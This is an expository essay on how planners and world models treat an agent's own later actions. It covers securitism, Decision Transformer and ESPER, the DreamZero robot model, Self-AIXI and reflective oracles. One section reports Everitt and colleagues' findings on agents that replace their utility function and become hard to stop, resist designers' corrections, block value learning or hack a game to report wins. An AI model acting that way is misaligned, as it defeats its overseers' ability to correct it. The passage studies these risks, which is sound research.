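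The mistake is to predict actions that Jones can still choose as a set. Goldman therefore proposed that an agent can perform a later act, in the relevant sense, only if wanting now to perform it would lead the agent to do it. Some philosophers have developed this idea into *securitism*, a view between actualism and possibilism. The idea also suggests that a planner should treat the actions it can settle now as free and predict the rest. If a robot sends four commands to its motors and can't cancel them, its planner should treat all four as free. If a different controller will choose the last three, the planner should predict those three.

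The 20% version of the professor's case fits less neatly into the traditional debate because it leaves open what he will do. *Probabilism* offers a solution designed for such cases. The relevant figure is −6 for a planner that maximises expected reward and can't settle the later choice now.

### Actions that change the later policy

The professor's 20% chance of writing may depend on what he does now. Suppose he can hire an assistant to remind him, which costs 1 and raises the chance to 90%. Accepting with the assistant is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. A planner that treats writing as a free choice never hires the assistant, because it values accepting at 10 without the assistant and 9 with one. A planner that always uses the current 20% values accepting with the assistant at −7. To get the correct value, a planner has to predict how hiring the assistant will change what the professor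 later does.

Practice can change a policy too. Suppose that each review the professor accepts raises his chance of writing the next one by 10 percentage points. Accepting eight invitations in a row is then worth −6 − 4 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 8. Rollouts that keep his current policy would predict −48, so he would never start. DreamerV3 encourages exploration by giving the actor a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, but it does not calculate the value of practice in this way.

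*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes learning from self-modification. It defines a policy as a rule that maps the agent's entire history to an action, so a Q-learning agent follows one policy throughout, even though its response to a particular situation changes as it learns. By this definition, a rollout that freezes the current actor evaluates a policy that a learning agent doesn't follow.

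In self-modification, an action changes the rule that chooses the agent's later actions. A robot might plug itself into a terminal and patch its code, or a Mars rover might run into a rock and damage its computer. Everitt and colleagues represent this by giving each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy or its next *utility function*, which scores how well things are going.

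They compare three ways to value such an action. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones it will have afterwards. In simplified notation, with γ as the discount factor and V as the value of what follows:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γ V(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u + γ V(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u + γ V(π′)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step with their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions.

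Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Suppose it wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per game, so winning every game would be worth 10 in total. A bug lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It can do this without affecting the current game, but afterwards it no longer cares about its moves and always loses.

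| Value function | Keeps its utility function | Replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to a utility function that equals 1 everywhere is optimal by this agent's standard, however badly it then does by the original function. In the worst case, the agent acts only to survive and keep receiving its new scores, and it could be hard to stop.

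The ignorant agent is indifferent to having its utility function replaced, because it predicts that its current policy will keep choosing good actions afterwards. It may therefore modify or damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic view, in which actions can't affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant. Planning with rollouts that always take their actions from the current policy has the same structure.

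A better world model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose model includes self-modification could still use the ignorant value function. For example, a rover might correctly predict that a rock will ruin its computer, but then evaluate the rest of the drive as though it would still follow its current policy.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function. It treats its present action as a free input and values that action by what it will really do afterwards, an approach that resembles actualism. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. If a new policy would choose worse after some possible observation, adopting it would have a lower expected value,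 so the agent would not adopt it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would not change its utility function if it required a strict gain before modifying itself. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Keeping the original utility function has drawbacks. If the designers specified it wrongly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will have an incentive to stop that learning. It may also turn off its own exploration, because random actions usually lower expected utility. It could still hack the chess program to report wins, because the proof covers changes to the utility function but not to the information it receives.

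The proof also assumes that the agent knows how each action will modify the agent itself. A robot with a learned world model would have to discover this from data. It would need records of how robots behaved after a patch or a collision, because a robot with a changed policy may choose differently in the same situation.

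## Models that predict the agent's actions too

A model can learn from such records if it predicts what the robot does as well as what happens next. For the corridor robot in square 2, it would learn the whole joint distribution, including the 0.72 probability of "EAST, then square 3", and not only the 0.9 probability of square 3 given EAST. Such a *joint model* can represent facts about the agent that a model with a free action input leaves out. For example, if overheating garbles a robot's commands and the log survives, the model can learn to expect garbled commands from a hot robot. But because a joint model only predicts what the agent will do, it needs a further rule for choosing what the agent should do.

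### Asking a model for a high score

The Trajectory Transformer, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), learns to predict each state, action and reward in a recorded episode from everything before it, much as a language model predicts the words in a sentence. One network therefore models both the dynamics and the behaviour policy. To act, it generates several continuations at once and keeps the ones with the most predicted reward. On standard tests with recorded data, it did about as well as the best methods designed for such data. But each continuation includes chance events as well as actions, so the search may favour actions whose high predicted reward depends on luck.

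*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) dropped the search. Its network takes the total reward the user wants, along with the past states and actions, and outputs the next action. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the training loss measures only errors in the actions, because Chen, Lu and colleagues argued that predicting states was unnecessary for good performance. The network therefore learns the behaviour policy, including how the recorded agent behaved in its best episodes. It does not learn the transition function, so it cannot predict what WEST would lead to.

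Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what can go wrong with a game that has three actions. One always earns 1. The other two are bets that lose on average, and the recorded agent chose each action a third of the time. One of the bets pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The other never pays exactly 1. If the user asks for a reward of 1, the network outputs each action as often as it occurred in episodes that earned 1:

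P(a | R) = P(a) P(R | a) / Σ_a′ P(a′) P(R | a′).

For the bet, this probability is (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1), or one third. The agent therefore bets a third of the time and earns (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17 on average, although it would earn 1 every time by never betting. More data doesn't help, because the network has learned this probability correctly. A planner with a free action input would compare 1 with −2.5 and never bet.

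The formula also contains P(a), which is how often the recorded agent took each action. If that agent had taken the bet 90% of the time and the safe action 10%, a network conditioned on a reward of 1 would bet about 82% of the time. Selecting episodes by their reward leaves out the lost bets, just as selecting only the successful jumps over a lava pit leaves out the falls.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this type can reliably reach a goal only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the predicted effects of its actions. Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups that reveal as little as possible about chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average reward. A won bet and a lost bet both get the label −2.5, so asking for a reward of 1 now selects only the safe action. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER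 won 81% of games, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer. ESPER must train a dynamics model that takes recorded actions as input to form the groups, and Paster and colleagues warn that the method may fail where nobody can learn a good dynamics model.

### Robots that imagine a video and act it out

A *world action model* generates a video of the near future together with the motor commands that go with it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe one from Nvidia called DreamZero. In simplified notation, it learns

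P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | past, video).

The second factor is an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the commands that connect one image to the next. The corridor's joint distribution splits the same way. From square 2, the robot moves to square 3 with probability 0.74, and if it does, the command was EAST with probability 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. This reverses the order of an ordinary world model, which starts with the action and predicts the result.

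DreamZero adds a few small components to a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Like Dreamer 4, it generates output by removing noise, but it generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and robot commands together. After the robot carries out the commands, real camera images replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't build up.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, which map images and an instruction directly to commands. The vision-language-action models in the table had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data before they were trained on DreamZero's data. All the tests used unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

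| Average progress through the task | DreamZero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| New tasks, such as untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% |

Progress is a generous measure. On a different robot arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on new tasks but completed only 22.5% of its attempts.

The first factor needs no action labels, so the model can also learn from video of other bodies. Adding 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks raised the robot's progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are about 8 and 10 points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

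Ye and colleagues stress that their model, DreamZero, outputs actions directly, while models of the form p(s′ | s, a) need planning or search. That is true of MuZero, but Dreamer avoids search by training a separate actor. A simple implementation of DreamZero takes 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Many optimisations reduced this to 0.15 seconds on two Nvidia GB200 chips, and the robot continues with its previous commands while the model computes. The engineers handled this delay outside the model, which has no more information about its own computing time than an ordinary world model.

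### Whose actions does the robot predict?

The commands in DreamZero's training data come from people who steered the robot by remote control for about 500 hours in homes, shops and offices. The model therefore predicts what such an operator would do and what the camera would then show. When the model runs, its predicted commands are also the robot's policy, because nothing else chooses the commands. Its video can still be a poor forecast of the robot's own attempts. If the robot fumbles a cup, the video may show a skilled operator's recovery that the robot can't reproduce. Ye and colleagues report that most failures started in the video, and that the robot carried out whatever the video showed.

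The operators may also have had information that the cameras missed. Suppose they usually knew which drawer held the scissors. When DreamZero reaches for a drawer at random, the latest images look like those from an operator who knew where the scissors were, so the model may predict scissors inside. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. Yu's result about hidden confounding also applies to any model that learns only from such recordings.

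Some designs learn the two factors from different data. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a separate network to translate video into commands, and says this network should ideally need only data from the robot's own undirected play. The network would then learn what the robot's commands do without being influenced by operators' hidden knowledge, though the video would still show other people's choices. *Action Images* (2026) instead represents commands as images, so that one video network can produce both the video and the commands. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes other designs, in which the policy uses the video network's internal features or predicts video only as an extra task during training.

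All of these models recover the demonstrators' policy, which ordinary world models omit, but they make actions harder to compare. DreamZero generates one future together with the matching commands, so a planner can't simply give it a different command and see what changes. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) argues that plausible-looking futures that don't match the action have limited value for closed-loop control. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the leading video generators model physics poorly, and how realistic their videos look doesn't indicate how accurate the physics is.

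### An agent that predicts its later choices

Theorists have studied joint models by altering AIXI. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the original, in which the agent's actions are free inputs to each candidate program. AIXI compares every possible way of continuing and assumes that it will choose optimally at each later step. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to accurately predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes.

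Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this search with a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a weighted mixture of environments, like AIXI's, and also a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h).

Here h is the history so far and ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π. After every action, the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight. Self-AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will behave as ζ predicts afterwards. It treats its present action as free and its later ones as predicted, as an actualist would when advising Professor Procrastinate.

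The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI, under the agent's own beliefs about the environment, shrinks to zero. The proof requires that the policy mixture include Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this second condition means that the behaviour the self-model predicts must not fall much further short of optimal after actions the agent avoids than after actions it takes.

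The professor's invitation shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose Self-AIXI is in his position, and its self-model predicts a 20% chance that it will write any review it accepts. Accepting is then worth −6, so it declines. If it did accept, it would write the review, because writing would then be worth 10 and not writing −10. But it never accepts, so it never observes itself writing, and the 20% estimate may never change. After accepting, the behaviour that the self-model predicts is worth 16 less than the best possible, whereas after declining there is no shortfall.

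Catt and colleagues conjecture that such cases are exotic. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the assumption by making the agent occasionally act at random. The professor's replacement would then sometimes accept, write the review and correct its self-model. Their result guarantees only near-optimal behaviour and still requires the mixture to include a correct model of the agent.

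Self-AIXI predicts the agent's later choices with a self-model instead of running a planner inside the planner, so the value it assigns to a plan depends on that self-model. AIXI can value accepting correctly if its beliefs about the environment are right, but Self-AIXI can still reject a good plan because it wrongly predicts that it will carry the plan out badly.

### One model for the agent and the world

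Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the agent learns nothing about the copy from learning about its own policy.

Wyeth and Hutter remove this separation in a variant they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that produces the whole history, actions included. A hypothesis ν gains weight if it predicted the agent's latest action:

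w(ν | h, a) ∝ w(ν) ν(h, a).

A model that also predicts the agent's actions treats the agent's choice as evidence about the world, so the calculation again includes the factor that an intervention drops. Theorists had usually assumed that an agent with such a model would fail to learn, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure in about the simplest possible environment, which returns whatever bit the agent chose. AIXI's model becomes permanently confident of this rule for every sequence of actions, but for some sequences joint AIXI's model never does. Joint AIXI's model also has to explain the actions, and the resulting errors affect its predictions of the environment.

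Wyeth and Hutter point out a large gap in the proof. An adversary chooses the troublesome actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them. The model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a small repair, rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, lets the model learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with chance events is an open question.

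*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for groups of agents. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a *universe* that contains the agent itself, its environment and any other agents. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. An agent whose prior favours short programs therefore expects similar agents to act alike, even if nobody has labelled one as a copy of the other.

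They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With a free action input, the copy's choice stays fixed as the planner varies its own, so defecting is better by at least 1. If the agent's joint model gives a 90% chance that the copy will make the same choice, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

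Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The theorem requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, and it doesn't guarantee that the agents' beliefs are right about actions that no agent takes.

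This approach recovers the environment's dependence on the agent's policy. But the agent now reasons as an evidential decision theorist, so anyone who thinks it should evaluate actions only by their effects will regard its cooperation as a mistake. The division by zero from the five-and-ten problem also returns, because Meulemans and colleagues leave conditional probabilities undefined after any history to which the model assigns zero probability.

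### Predictors that predict themselves

These theorems assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about itself, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to satisfy with two agents, because each agent's hypotheses must include the other's policy, and each policy depends on that agent's own hypotheses. Adding a missing policy to one agent's hypotheses changes how that agent behaves, so the other agent's hypotheses must be updated again.

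The simplest example of the difficulty is a program that does the opposite of what a predictor says it will do. Suppose program D calls a predictor to check whether D will output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so any definite answer is wrong.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers some questions at random. One can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p, no if it is less, and may randomise if the two are equal. Suppose D asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would answer yes and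 D would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were less than one half, the oracle would answer no and D would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. This resembles the solution in Death in Damascus, where the agent's only stable policy was to choose each city with equal probability.

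No ordinary program can compute such an oracle exactly. If one could, a programmer could rewrite D to calculate the chance of a yes instead of asking the oracle, then output 0 if that chance was above one half and 1 otherwise. The new D would not be random, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and D would then do the opposite. Even a rough estimate of the chance would cause this contradiction.

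A program can still approach an oracle's answers step by step. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles whose answers are the limit of a computable sequence of guesses. D can't exploit the guesses because there is no general way to tell when they have settled. The paper gives Self-AIXI a version of this oracle, which lets its list of policies include its own. All the agents must share the same oracle, though, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that agents using one have unlimited computing power. As an alternative, Meulemans and colleagues offer a different self-referential predictor, which they prove exists. A reflective oracle makes the agent an ordinary part of its environment, but nobody can run the resulting model exactly, whereas the corridor's transition function fits in a table with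 eight rows.

### Adding the policy as an input

Designers can also keep the action as a free input and give the model a description of the policy as well:

P(s′ | s, a, π).

This is a *policy-conditioned* environment model. It doesn't need to predict the agent's actions, because the policy does that. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view a policy as an "action model", which gives the probability of each action given the history and the task. A rollout can draw each action from the action model and pass it, along with the policy's description, to the environment model.

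For the self-driving car company, the action a would be how a car drives today, and π would be how the company's cars usually drive. The model could then learn that other drivers cut off cars that always give way. To use the model properly, the planner has to vary π along with a. If it varies only a, it repeats the error that led to two-boxing against the policy-reading predictor in Newcomb's problem.

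Giving the network a description of the policy might help even where the policy doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action. Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model at each stage of training was most accurate for the policy from that stage. With a description of the policy, the network could learn different predictions for the situations that different policies reach, instead of a compromise between them.

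The main advantage of taking the action as a free input is that one transition function serves every plan and every policy. A policy-conditioned model instead needs records from many policies, like the navigation app's trials of different values of p. It also needs a short description of each policy, which can omit the features that other drivers respond to. A plan such as "EAST four times" doesn't specify a policy, so the planner has to choose which one to enter. When the planner finds a policy unlike any in the data, the model has to extrapolate to both the policy and its unfamiliar actions.
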